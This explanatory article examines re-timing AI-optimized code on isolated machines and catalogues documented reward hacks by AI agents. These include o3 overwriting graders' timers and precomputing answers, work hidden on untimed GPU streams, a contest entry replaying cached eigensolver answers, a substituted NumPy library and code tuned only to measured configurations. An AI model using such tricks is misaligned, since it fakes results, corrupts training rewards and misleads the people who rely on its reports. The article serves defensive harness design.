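# Re-benchmarking optimized code on dedicated hardware the agent cannot reach

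## Timing as a reward, and why the code is run again elsewhere

Re-benchmarking means timing optimized code again after the AI agent that wrote it has finished, on a separate machine the agent never touched. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward whatever scored well. If the task is to make a program faster, the reward depends on the program's measured running time. This measurement varies from run to run for reasons unrelated to the code. The agent's code also runs during the measurement and may be able to interfere with it. Re-benchmarking removes some of the resulting errors but not others.

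The policy is the model being trained or tested. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the submission, which is the code the policy hands in at the end.

### From running time to reward

In a performance-optimization task the policy starts from a program that already works. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, supply a correct but deliberately slow codebase and name a figure to improve. The policy then has to find where the time goes, change the code, and confirm that the change helped without breaking anything. The remedy may be a compiler option, a better memory layout or a different algorithm. Some tasks are whole applications: among the 32 that Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, adapted from scientific computing is a simulation of air flowing around a wing section, which must still run all 250 iterations and write five complete snapshots of the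 flow. Others consist of a single GPU kernel, which Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RealisticTritonBench*, define as a function that a graphics processor executes in parallel across a large number of threads. (The kernel of an operating system is unrelated.)

Tests of a bug fix usually give the same result each time, but running times vary. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that they shift with the operating system's scheduling, the contents of the processor's caches and competition for memory bandwidth, so the same patch can look faster in one run and slower in the next.

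The usual measure is the speedup, which is the baseline's running time divided by the submission's. The baseline is the program the submission has to beat, most often the code as the policy received it. If the baseline takes 12 seconds and the submission takes 8, the speedup is 1.5×, and the running time has fallen by a third.

Designers turn that ratio into a reward in different ways. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write GPU kernels, scored an incorrect kernel at zero and a correct one at 0.3 plus its speedup, so the submission above would get 1.8. Liu and colleagues score the fraction of running time saved, with zero for a program that is wrong or no faster, so the same submission would get 0.33. If the timer reports 0.8 seconds when the code actually took 8, the apparent speedup is 15×. The first formula then gives 15.3, more than eight times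 the reward for the true time, and the second gives 0.93, a little under three times. A reward with an upper limit reduces the gain from a false speedup (a measured speedup that does not come from doing the required work faster) but does not eliminate it.

Raw running time can be a poor reward even when it is measured reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used it as the reward on competitive-programming problems, with a carefully calibrated timing service. The model's rate of producing correct programs at least as fast as the median human solution rose by 15%, but its rate of producing correct programs of any speed fell by 2 to 4%. They also tested a reward based on how the program's time ranks among those of human solutions to the same problem.

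### What the harness does

The harness is the program that runs the submission, checks its output and times it. *KREX* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a GPU kernel. The harness imports the software libraries, compiles the kernel, generates inputs and compares the output with that of a trusted reference. It then runs the kernel a few times untimed as a warm-up, which lets one-off initialization finish and the caches reach a steady state, so that the early timed runs resemble the later ones. Finally, it times repeated runs and reports a summary such as the median. In a representative command on the machines used in the paper, the timed loop took 0.22 of 2.6 seconds, and start-up and compilation took most of the rest.

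NVIDIA's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten warm-up runs and fifty timed runs, and repeats this sequence three times. It clears the GPU's cache before every timed run so that leftover data cannot speed up the run. Its reference implementation defines the right answer and may be slow, while a separate, better optimized baseline program sets the time to beat.

According to NVIDIA's *How to Implement Performance Metrics in CUDA C/C++*, a kernel launch returns control to the CPU immediately, without waiting for the GPU to finish, so a simple CPU timer measures only the launch. The harness can make the CPU wait for the GPU before stopping the timer, or it can use events in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for its GPUs. It places one event before the kernel and one after it in a stream, a queue of operations that the GPU carries out in order. The GPU records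 a timestamp when it reaches each event, and the difference between the two is the kernel's running time, with a resolution of about half a microsecond.

Very short kernels give misleading timings even when the timer hasn't been tampered with. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* found that dozens of the benchmark's problems finished within microseconds, where the overhead of launching a kernel can outweigh the computation time. It aimed to resize the tasks to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds.

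NVIDIA's *Event Management* requires a CUDA event to belong to the same context as its stream (roughly, the same program's working state on the GPU), and an event shared between processes cannot record timing data. A harness that relies on CUDA events therefore normally keeps its timer in the same process as the code it is timing.

### The rerun, step by step

A rerun is a second timing of the submission, done after the episode on a machine the policy had no access to, called the scoring machine. Liu and colleagues' procedure shows the parts of a rerun well, although they built it to test models rather than to train them.

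Re-benchmarking begins when the episode ends. During the episode, the policy has eight hours and can call a public test any number of times. The test rebuilds the current program, runs it on a few inputs, typically two, and reports whether the output was right and how long the run took. The policy uses these results to guide its search, but they don't count toward the final score.

The harness then freezes the source files and copies them to the scoring machine. Background processes, environment settings, warm caches and compiled files stay on the episode's machine. A hidden verifier on the scoring machine builds the program from scratch using the submitted files. A compiled file from the episode could contain anything, whereas a fresh build at least ties the timed program to source that somebody can read. This safeguard is imperfect, because Lin and colleagues have seen source files with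 ready-made machine code embedded as text.

A program with wrong output gets zero, however fast it is. The verifier checks the output on private inputs, typically four, many of them larger than the public ones or newly randomized. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) separates inputs further by generating practice inputs and grading inputs from two different secret seeds, so a policy can ask for practice scores without learning anything about the inputs that decide its grade. It also lets the experimenter choose how much feedback the policy gets, from unlimited scoring and submissions to a blind mode with one submission and no practice scores.

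The verifier only then starts timing, running the unmodified program and the submission alternately in the same sandbox. If it reused an older baseline time, a machine that had since become 10% slower would make every submission look worse than it is. For their main results, Liu and colleagues scored all the final programs on one machine without a network connection. They bound each program to four or eight processor cores, a technique called core pinning, which stops the operating system from moving it to other cores. As a control, they put the unmodified programs through the same procedure, for which a perfect measurement would give 1×. The 32 results ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×, with a median of 0.999×. Unchanged code therefore never appeared more than 2% faster, though each program went through the procedure only once.

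The last step is to compute the reward and send it to the scoreboard in a benchmark, or to the waiting training algorithm in reinforcement learning.

Other setups let agents send code to the judging machine during the episode. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents working on one set of GPU kernels send a single file to a dedicated remote judge, which keeps the best valid version and grades it again at the end. For another set of kernels in the same paper, where launch overhead dominates the run time, the final grade can be lower than the timings during the run if other programs compete for the host machine.

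### Where false speedups come from

Whether a rerun helps depends on where the false speedup came from: the state of the episode's machine, the process that timed the code, or the submission itself.

Unchanged code will look faster if the machine is busy while the baseline runs and idle while the submission runs. Feng and colleagues replayed benchmarking commands with eight sharing each GPU, and the reported kernel times were 1.5 to 3.2 times as long as when the commands ran alone. In another test, they compared two kernels that took 49.0 and 50.3 microseconds on a free GPU. With 64 agents sharing GPUs, the same kernels measured 53.9 and 49.3 microseconds, so an agent using those timings would have kept the slower one. When Chambon and colleagues timed unchanged code again on machines that were also doing the training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average.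 A policy with a command line on the machine could also create such conditions on purpose, for instance by leaving a process running that slows the baseline.

None of that carries over when the code moves to the scoring machine. That machine has its own state, so it should be a quiet machine, meaning one that runs no other work and has its main sources of timing variation fixed. Besides core pinning, fixing them usually involves clock locking, which holds a processor at a fixed frequency so that heat and load do not change its speed.

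Running the code on a new machine does not by itself remove a fault in the measuring process. If the timer runs inside the submission's own process, the submission can interfere with it. Lin and colleagues list code that overwrote the timing function, and code that did its work on background threads or on streams that the CUDA events did not cover. Copying the harness and the submission together to a new machine copies the trick too. Whether the trick works depends on where the timer runs. A timer in a separate process, which the submission has no permission to modify, never calls the overwritten function.

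Other false speedups are part of the code itself, so they persist when it runs on new hardware. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the AI agent Twinkle explains that its entry in a public contest returned an answer it had saved before the timer started. Cui and colleagues describe a policy that worked out how the validator exercised the program and then fitted the source code to those conditions. New inputs may prevent both, and in the procedure of Liu and colleagues the private inputs serve this purpose, as they would on any machine. The saved answer was also partly a measurement problem, since it worked only because the harness timed the code on inputs it had already used in an untimed check. Cui and colleagues note that fitting code to a known workload can be sound engineering, and that a benchmark's designers have to decide whether to reward speed on one workload or on a family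 of them.

Two checks can expose false speedups that remain when the code is run again on separate hardware. The first uses hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as instructions, cycles or cache misses. A count far too low for the job suggests that the program skipped some of it. The second uses the speed-of-light bound, the shortest time in which given hardware could do the required arithmetic and data movement. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates this bound for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes about 137 billion operations, which at a peak of 990 trillion per second requires 0.138 milliseconds, and moving the data requires at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has skipped work or was not timed correctly. The bound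 is loose, however, so this check misses false speedups whose measured times are above it.

Hardware that the agent "cannot reach" is hardware on which the policy has no session. The policy cannot open a command line there, look through the files, start a process, or revise its code after watching a run. But its code still executes there, with whatever permissions the harness grants. Liu and colleagues cut the network and make no calls to the model during scoring, so the code can neither send anything out nor receive new instructions. It can still carry instructions that the policy wrote in advance, such as to search for the timer or to behave differently on unfamiliar hardware. In training, the reward goes back after every episode, so the training algorithm will reinforce a trick that works on the scoring machine.

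## Recorded false speedups, and which ones a rerun removes

Benchmark designers and training teams have documented many false speedups since 2025, and most of them would still appear on new hardware. A plain rerun copies the harness unchanged to the scoring machine and uses the same inputs in the same order. It changes only the hardware, so it can only remove a false speedup that depended on the episode's machine. A rerun with a changed harness also alters the measurement, for instance by moving the timer to another process or by timing the code on inputs it has not run on before.

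### Noise and leftover files

Noise is the simplest cause of false speedups. In KernelBench, the Stanford lab's collection of 250 tasks, a model must replace programs written in the machine-learning library PyTorch with faster GPU kernels. *KernelZero* (2026), a paper on generating such kernels, reports that running several programs on one GPU made both the correctness checks and the timings unreliable. Its own evaluation runs one candidate per GPU at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, also gave each timing its own GPU but still saw occasional large false speedups, which they screened out by timing the code again on a second GPU of the same type. A plain rerun works against errors like these because the same disturbance is unlikely to favour the same code twice.

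A rerun can also remove some deliberate shortcuts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights almost unchanged. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in all 21 runs that METR counted, for example by computing the answer in advance and storing it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports ten runs of the same task, and a language model judge marked all ten as cheating. The obvious shortcut in this task is to copy the finished baseline weights and skip the training.

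A rerun removes this false speedup if the harness sends only source files to the scoring machine, because the script then arrives without the saved weights and has to train. If the harness sends the whole working folder, the saved weights go along and a plain rerun repeats the result. Using different training data for the rerun would also prevent this, since the saved weights would be wrong for that data. The verifier must also keep its own reference weights where the script cannot read them.

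Instructions did little to prevent the cheating. o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when METR added a request not to reward hack (game the score), and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, differences of that size mean little. A threat of disqualification worked better in the repetition, where three of ten runs cheated, but ten runs is a small sample for judging a defence.

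### Work the timer did not see

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench, whose harness timed code with two CUDA events on the GPU's main stream. If the code moves its work to a second stream, which can run independently, almost nothing remains between the two events, and the harness records the end time while the GPU is still computing. The harness then waited for the whole GPU to finish, so the outputs were complete and correct by the time it compared them.

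Of 250 generated implementations, 82 (32.8%) exploited the timing flaw, and the apparent overall speedup was 18×. After the timing was repaired and other safeguards were added, the finished model averaged a 3.12× speedup, with a median of 1.42×. The two averages come from different stages of the project, so their ratio does not measure how much the timing error inflated the speedup.

A plain rerun of one of those 82 programs would give almost the same figure even on a perfectly quiet machine, and anyone who took agreement between machines as proof would become more confident in a wrong number. The fix has to be in the harness, which must know about every stream and make the main stream wait for all the others before it records the end time. Lin and colleagues instead forbid extra streams and accept that this rules out some legitimate optimizations. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by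 timing a whole AI framework from a separate client process, so hidden work either lengthens the measured time or leaves the output wrong.

The largest count of such tricks comes from NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. Lin and colleagues ran optimizing agents on its 235 problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%), using run-time checks and a language model that read the code. They sort the tricks into three families: concurrency (hiding work from the timer), caching (keeping answers from earlier calls) and environment manipulation (changing the test conditions). The most common trick, found in 259 submissions, was computing at a lower numerical precision than the problem required. Another 134 replaced functions that the timer relied on, 100 hid work on an untimed stream, and 67 returned cached outputs. Less common tricks included using background threads and doing the calculation once for the correctness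 check, then skipping it.

These agents were already sending their code to a remote sandbox that locked the GPU's clocks, ran one benchmark at a time on each GPU and started a separate process for each submission. The sandbox already had most of the hardware controls that a rerun would provide, and the agents still tried the tricks.

One of the concurrency cases is hard to tell from a bug. A CUDA graph records GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran on a different stream during recording, so the graph did not capture its work. The recording pass filled the output buffer with the right answer, and each timed replay did nothing. A plain rerun would make the same empty recording and fill the buffer the same way. A harness that wiped the buffer before the timed replay and checked the output afterward would catch it.

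Timing a kernel on any machine won't reveal that it uses lower precision, which accounts for 44% of the rejected submissions. Lin and colleagues classify this as environment manipulation, but the reported time is accurate because lower-precision arithmetic is faster. They addressed it with a stricter correctness check, and they allow lower precision on problems where the output still passes.

A submission can also tamper with the timer. On METR's kernel-writing task, o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs by overwriting the grader's timer or copying its answer. One submission that METR published disabled the command that makes the grader wait for the GPU, so the timer stopped early. It also searched the running program for the reference answer the grader had already computed, and returned it. Both steps require the grader and the submission to share a process, which they would do again in a plain rerun.

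Software other than NVIDIA's is also a target. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, lists stale outputs and tampering with the timer or profiler among the attacks its harness has to block.

### The eigensolver

Twinkle's entry with the saved answers reached first place in July 2026 in a contest run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. Each program had to compute the eigendecomposition of symmetric matrices, which means finding the directions that a matrix only stretches or flips (its eigenvectors) and the factor for each (its eigenvalues). Entries ran on an NVIDIA B200 GPU and were ranked by the geometric mean of their times on 13 workloads, which ranged from twenty 32×32 matrices to eight 2048×2048 matrices.

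The agent had first spent days on a real solver that sorted matrices by structure and used a suitable method for each kind. When nearly all the eigenvalues lay close to +1 or −1, for example, a special method took about 8.4 milliseconds, against well over 100 for a general one. The best version that passed every check had a geometric mean of 29.932 milliseconds, which would have placed it just outside the top twenty. Twinkle then tried saving answers, and the leaderboard showed 1.203 milliseconds, about 25 times as fast as the real solver and nearly six times as fast as the second-place entry.

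The harness made this possible by running the submission twice on the same test inputs. For each workload, it generated a fixed list of matrices, ran the submission on copies of them without timing it, and checked the answers. It then started the timer and called the submission again, in the same process, on matrices with the same contents. During the untimed call, the submission solved each problem properly and stored the answer under a fingerprint made from the matrix's shape and 256 of its entries. During the timed call, it recomputed the fingerprint, looked up the answer and returned it. Computing the fingerprint took most of the remaining 1.2 milliseconds.

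The usual precautions missed this. The harness cleared the GPU's cache before each timed run, but the stored answers, up to about 900 megabytes, were in the process's ordinary memory. The harness also checked the output again after timing, but the output was a correct eigendecomposition of the input matrix, and none of the checks established when the submission had computed it.

Rerunning the submission on a clean machine of the same type would not remove this speedup, because the speedup doesn't depend on anything left over from the episode. Only the source code is copied, so the new process starts with no stored answers. The harness then generates its matrices, perhaps from a new secret seed, and calls the submission for the untimed check, which stores the answers. The timed call returns those stored answers, again in about 1.2 milliseconds. Locked clocks and an idle GPU would only make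 that time more consistent.

Twinkle proposes that no timed input appear before its timed call or in a later one. A secret seed alone is not enough, because if the harness times the same secret matrix several times, the first call fills the store for the rest. Running the check and each timed call in its own process would also work, but would add start-up time. A first call that takes far longer than the later ones is a warning sign, and checking for it takes less work.

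A service that repeatedly receives the same matrix should save the result, and 1.2 milliseconds would be an honest figure for a repeated request. But the contest was meant to compare solvers that start afresh on every call. The stored-answer version was also unsafe in general use, because two different matrices could agree at all 256 sampled positions, and the program would then return the first matrix's answer for the second. By July 13 the entry was gone from the ranking, and the entrant's remaining accepted result stood 27th at 39.976 milliseconds.

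*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found the same loophole by having one model attack a GPU-kernel harness and another repair it. Once the repaired harness checked every timed output, the attacking model began saving answers for repeated inputs, and the next repair gave every timed call a fresh input. A separate evaluation found that the code could still exploit the harness by doing the work on the CPU while the harness was timing the GPU.

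### Answers left in GPU memory

KernelBench's original harness also passed code that was fast because it computed little or nothing. The harness ran the reference implementation immediately before the submission. PyTorch may reuse memory that a program has freed, so the submission's output could be placed in the same block where the reference had just written the right answer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that passed this way without doing anything. Baronio and colleagues found that a kernel could compute part of the output correctly and rely on the reference's values, still in memory, for the rest.

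Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a related route to a false speedup, in which a kernel gets the answer by reading past the end of its own memory. They also estimate that KernelBench overstated models' ability to write correct kernels by 31 percentage points, but they attribute this to limited testing of inputs, so the figure does not measure the effect of the memory fault.

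A plain rerun on a new GPU reproduces the fault, because the harness runs the reference first, which puts the answer back in memory. Baronio and colleagues removed the fault on the same machine by running the submission before the reference. Evaluations still need to guard against it, and the KernelBench evaluation in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes protection against reused reference outputs.

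### Code that is fast only under test

In the remaining cases the timing is accurate, and the problem is what the code does. GSO is a benchmark in which models speed up real software repositories. A task counts as solved if the patch passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 judge each patch several times against a written rubric and took the majority verdict. On average, this method classified 30% of a model's solutions as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. Only 1 to 5% also met the full speed requirement, because most of the tricks were not fast enough. Even so, adjusting for hacks moved o3 from second place on the leaderboard to sixth.

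The judge also flags code that really is faster, so those percentages are not rates of false speedup. For instance, GPT-5 was asked to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a library for numerical work. Its patch stored the exponential of each of the 65,536 possible half-precision values and looked the answers up. This does save time, but the judge flagged it because the patch wraps the public function in a special case for one kind of call and leaves the underlying operation as slow as before.

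Other patches gained speed by breaking correct behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that decides whether a list of row numbers is consecutive by checking only the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program returns the wrong rows. A Gemini model made another library faster by deleting a feature that lets users save certain objects to disk. A rerun on any machine would time both patches accurately, but only a test of the missing behaviour would reveal the errors.

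The most elaborate case in GSO depends on both the submitted code and the software installed on the machine. o3 added a file that runs whenever Python starts. The file made Python load a different, preinstalled copy of NumPy instead of the one under test, with a function of o3's own substituted in. The trick would work again on a scoring machine built from the same software image, because that machine would also have the second copy, but it would fail on a machine without it.

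In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often optimized code is fast only on the configurations used to score it. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography, on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, the model proposed one new version and received its speed on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The search kept the new version if it beat the old one. Gallego then scored the final winner on a configuration the search had not used. Of the 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the starting code on the visible configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on the unused one.

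Nine of the 16 failures were configuration fingerprinting, in which the code is tuned for the measured configurations and neglects the rest, although nobody had asked the models to cheat. Usually the program reads a parameter, takes a fast path if the value is one of those measured, and otherwise takes a slow general path. One kernel by Opus 4.7 was 8.14 times as fast as the starting code when measured during the search, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-back configuration. For a Fourier transform by GPT-5.5, the figures were 2.95 and 0.23. In the other seven failures, two programs gave wrong answers on the held-back configuration and three used a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes. The last two failures were harmless because the held-back configuration already ran close to the hardware's limit.

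A rerun would reproduce the 8.14× speedup every time. Gallego took the median of three repetitions of ten timed runs, and on tasks limited by arithmetic the scores varied by less than 1%. The changed harness has to time the code on new configurations as well as check its answers there. Eight of the nine fingerprinting winners gave correct answers on the held-back configuration but ran slower than the starting code.

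The new configurations must also be hard to guess. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-back configuration, and four winners contained a branch written for it. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the searches, those branches disappeared, and in one case the speedup on the held-back configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Sizes that are not powers of two, such as 192 and 1536, revealed code written only for powers of two.

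Gallego also proves a bound on how far selection alone can inflate a score. Suppose the score is an average over N configurations drawn at random, each contributing a value within a range of width B, and the search receives k bits of feedback in all. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, the true score is no more than r below the measured one, where

r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

With ten rounds of one-bit verdicts (better or worse), three configurations, and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B. This is wider than the whole range, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B takes about 530 configurations. Because N is the number of configurations, timing the same three again on a better machine does not tighten the bound. The 30% figure is rough because it comes from one chip and a single search for each pairing of task and model.

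### The cases sorted by source

The table groups the cases by whether the false speedup came from the machine, the timing process or the submission. If a case needs a particular change to the harness, the last column lists it.

| Case | Source | Plain rerun | Rerun with a changed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timings on a shared GPU (*KernelZero*) | Machine | Removes it, if the scoring machine is quiet | Removes it; no change needed |
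| Saved weights in the training-script task (METR) | Machine | Removes it if only source files move | Removes it with new training data, even if the folder moves |
| Work on unwatched streams (Li and colleagues; Lin and colleagues) | Timing process | Survives | Removed by waiting for all streams, or by timing from outside |
| Overwritten timer or wait command (METR; Lin and colleagues) | Timing process | Survives | Removed by a timer in a protected separate process |
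| Empty CUDA graph (Lin and colleagues) | Timing process | Survives | Removed by wiping the output and checking the timed replay |
| Reference answer left in GPU memory (Baronio and colleagues) | Timing process | Survives | Removed by running the submission first |
| Eigensolver with stored answers (Twinkle) | Submission, helped by repeated inputs | Survives | Removed by a fresh input for every timed call |
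| Lower numerical precision (Lin and colleagues) | Submission | Survives | Survives any new timer; needs stricter tolerances |
| Substituted copy of NumPy (Shetty and Jain) | Submission, helped by installed software | Survives on the same software image | Removed if the machine has no second copy |
| Deleted features and incomplete checks (Shetty and Jain) | Submission | Survives | Survives any new timer; needs tests of the missing behaviour |
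| Configuration fingerprinting (Gallego) | Submission | Survives | Survives any new timer; needs timing on unguessable configurations |

### How often current models cheat

Many of these cases involve models from 2025. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

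The scenarios cover general agent tasks, not only timing, so the rates do not measure how often a model would fake a speedup. METR's figures for o3 suggest that the cheating rate depends heavily on the task. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in 25% of runs on the kernel task. METR tentatively attributes the difference to o3 being able to read the entire scoring function on the kernel task and others like it.

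Even the lowest rate could matter in training. If a policy successfully gamed the timer in 0.8% of episodes, training could reinforce that behavior 80 times in 10,000 episodes, often with rewards well above those for legitimate speedups. A finished model's rate therefore doesn't reliably predict what a policy will do while it trains against a harness with a loophole.

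## Experiments on making a machine quiet and its clock steady

A rerun removes noise only if the scoring machine is quiet, and servers are not quiet by default. Their processors speed up and slow down with heat and load, and their operating systems move programs from core to core. Averaging over many runs helps if these disturbances affect the baseline and the submission alike, but not if they always favour the same program, for example if the harness always times the submission first, while the chip is cool.

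### Clock speed and heat on CPUs

A modern CPU raises its clock above the rated speed when its temperature and power limits allow, which Intel calls Turbo Boost. Bakhvalov (2019) ran one program on an Intel chip with boost on and then off. The clock averaged 2.71 GHz and the program took 12.0 seconds with boost, compared with 2.29 GHz and 13.1 seconds without it. A harness that timed the baseline without boost and then timed identical code with boost would report a false speedup of 1.10×. Boost raised the clock speed by 18% but sped up the program by only about 10%, probably because main memory does not speed up with the processor.

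How far a core can boost depends on how busy the other cores are. Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Benchmarking Requirements and Solutions*, ran copies of a program-verification tool on a server with eight-core chips. Without boost, every core ran at 2.6 GHz. With boost, a core could reach 3.4 GHz if the others were idle but only 3.0 GHz if all eight were busy. Going from one copy to eight raised total CPU time by 22% without boost and 39% with it. The 22% came from competition for cache and memory, and the changing clock added the rest.

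Linux has two settings for keeping the clock steady. The frequency governor controls how the system picks a clock speed, and its "performance" mode favours high speed over saving power. A separate switch turns boost off. An operator needs both because boost can still change the clock speed under the "performance" governor, according to BoringSSL's *Reducing Variance*.

In *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*, NVIDIA engineers Fiser and Jodłowski measured how a server's CPU clock settings affected the time it took to launch an empty GPU kernel. Under the default settings, launches averaged 2.70 microseconds with a standard deviation of 16% of the average, and the cores' clock speeds ranged from about 2.8 to 3.6 GHz. With the "performance" governor and boost turned off, the cores stayed close to 2.19 GHz and the standard deviation fell to 3%. The average launch was no slower,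 at 2.61 microseconds.

### Sharing cores and memory

Many CPUs present each physical core to the operating system as two virtual cores, which share execution units and the nearest caches. Intel calls this hyperthreading. When Beyer and colleagues ran two copies of their tool on separate physical cores, 2,414 verification tasks took 16 hours of CPU time. On two virtual cores of the same physical core, the tasks took 25 hours, an increase of 53% based on the unrounded times. Switching hyperthreading off, as Bakhvalov advises, avoids this slowdown, as does leaving one virtual core of each pair idle. Giving each program its own physical core still doesn't isolate it fully, since eight copies lost 22% to shared cache and memory. Beyer and colleagues caution that these percentages apply only to their tool and machine.

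Memory placement affects timing on servers with more than one processor, because each processor has its own bank of memory and reaches the others' more slowly. Forcing the verification tool to use the distant bank slowed it by 6.8%. The effect on data transfers is larger. Fiser and Jodłowski copied data from a GPU to the server's main memory at 6.1 gigabytes per second, with a standard deviation of 15%. After they bound the program to the processor nearest the GPU and to that processor's memory, the rate rose to 11.3 gigabytes per second, with almost no variation. The same binding reduced the variation in launch time from 3% to 1%.

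A program can undo core pinning because Linux lets a process change its own list of permitted cores, as Beyer and colleagues point out. This is harmless if the program is cooperative, but a submission may be trying to game the score. A harness can prevent this with a control group, a Linux mechanism that imposes limits on a set of processes from outside.

Interrupts are brief pauses in which the operating system takes over a core, for instance to run its own timer. A program that sleeps while it waits for a GPU can also be delayed, because the system takes time to wake it. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), which compared one GPU workload written in CUDA C++, Rust and Triton, found that waking took roughly 130 microseconds and affected some versions more than others. One version occasionally appeared to take four times as long as normal, although a separate probe showed that its kernel time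 was steady. The harness now launches the kernel several times in each timed window and divides the total time by the number of launches, so one late wake-up has less effect on the result.

### Wafer's thirty-second compile

Core migration also caused a well-documented case of a harness disturbing its own measurement. In one suite of KernelArena, Wafer's set of GPU-kernel benchmarks, four AI models wrote 24 submissions, and the harness compared them with kernels from FlashInfer, an existing library, on a B200 GPU. Arellano's *Where Did My Microseconds Go?* found that the script compiled each submission after timing the library's kernel and before timing the submission. Compiling took about 30 seconds, during which Linux moved the benchmark's Python process to another core.

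The kernel runs on the GPU, but the CPU launches it. For each launch, the CPU reads data structures that are normally in its core's cache. When the launching process moves to another core, that core's cache does not hold them, so the first launches after the move are slow.

Arellano isolated the effect with a single kernel. The library's version took 16.39 microseconds on core 255. After the compile, the process was on core 118, and the submission took 23.64 microseconds with no warm-up. With ten warm-up runs it took 18.45 microseconds, and with 100 it took the same. The move had therefore inflated the time by 28%, and the speedup would have come out as 0.69× instead of 0.89×. (Arellano describes the warmed-up submission as 12% faster than the library's kernel, but by his own figures it took about 13% longer.)

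The fix is to pin the process to its current core before compiling and release it afterwards. With pinning and no warm-up, the submission took 18.89 microseconds, about 2% above its settled time. In another comparison without warm-up, pinning cut the time from 36.07 to 19.34 microseconds.

Wafer's published rankings were probably sound, because the suite already used 500 warm-up runs and ten had been enough to hide the effect. Wafer still added the pin and raised the default to 5,000 warm-up runs. The error would matter in a harness that compiles the submission just before timing it and hardly warms up. The submission would then measure slower than it really is, and in training, legitimate code would earn less reward than it should. If the harness compiled the baseline last, the baseline would measure too slow and the submission would be credited with a false speedup.

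### Memory layout

Some errors remain even on a perfectly quiet machine because they are the same in every run. The newsletter *Musings on computer systems* distinguishes noise, such as interrupts and heat, from what it calls performance instability, where speed depends deterministically on small details such as the location of data in memory.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues tested whether programs run faster when the compiler uses optimization level O3 instead of O2. They ran 12 standard C programs on lightly loaded machines and repeated every measurement. Then they varied two things that should make no difference. One was the size of the Unix environment, a block of text settings that the system copies into a program's memory when it starts. The other was the link order, the order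 in which the build tools join compiled files into one program.

In perlbench, the measured effect of O3 ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup across 33 link orders. In another program, lbm, adding bytes to a variable that the program never used changed the effect from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. These were extreme cases. For the typical program, link order shifted the result by 2 percentage points on one processor and 8 on an older one. But the error bars were narrow, so repeating the test in a single setup would only have increased confidence in that setup's result.

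The researchers traced the environment effect to the stack, the region of memory that holds a program's local variables. A larger environment moves the stack to a different address, which changes how the local variables line up with the processor's internal structures. When they fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of memory.

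A submission's code differs from its baseline's, so its layout differs too, and part of a small speedup may come from a lucky layout. A scoring machine that builds and runs the program in the same way will reproduce that part. A policy that tries many trivial variants and keeps the fastest will tend to select for lucky layouts. The gain may vanish on another type of processor, since Mytkowicz and colleagues found that the best link order on one of their machines was not the best on the other. Layout could account for all of a 5% speedup but is very unlikely to account for a 3× speedup.

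Their remedy was to randomize the setup. Across 484 combinations of link order and environment size, O3 made perlbench faster by 0.7 ± 0.3%. Curtsinger and Berger (2013) automated the idea in *STABILIZER*. They argue that one compiled program is a single sample from all its possible layouts, however often it runs. Their tool places functions, stack frames and newly allocated data at random addresses, then reshuffles the functions and the stack every half second as the program runs, so each run averages over many layouts.

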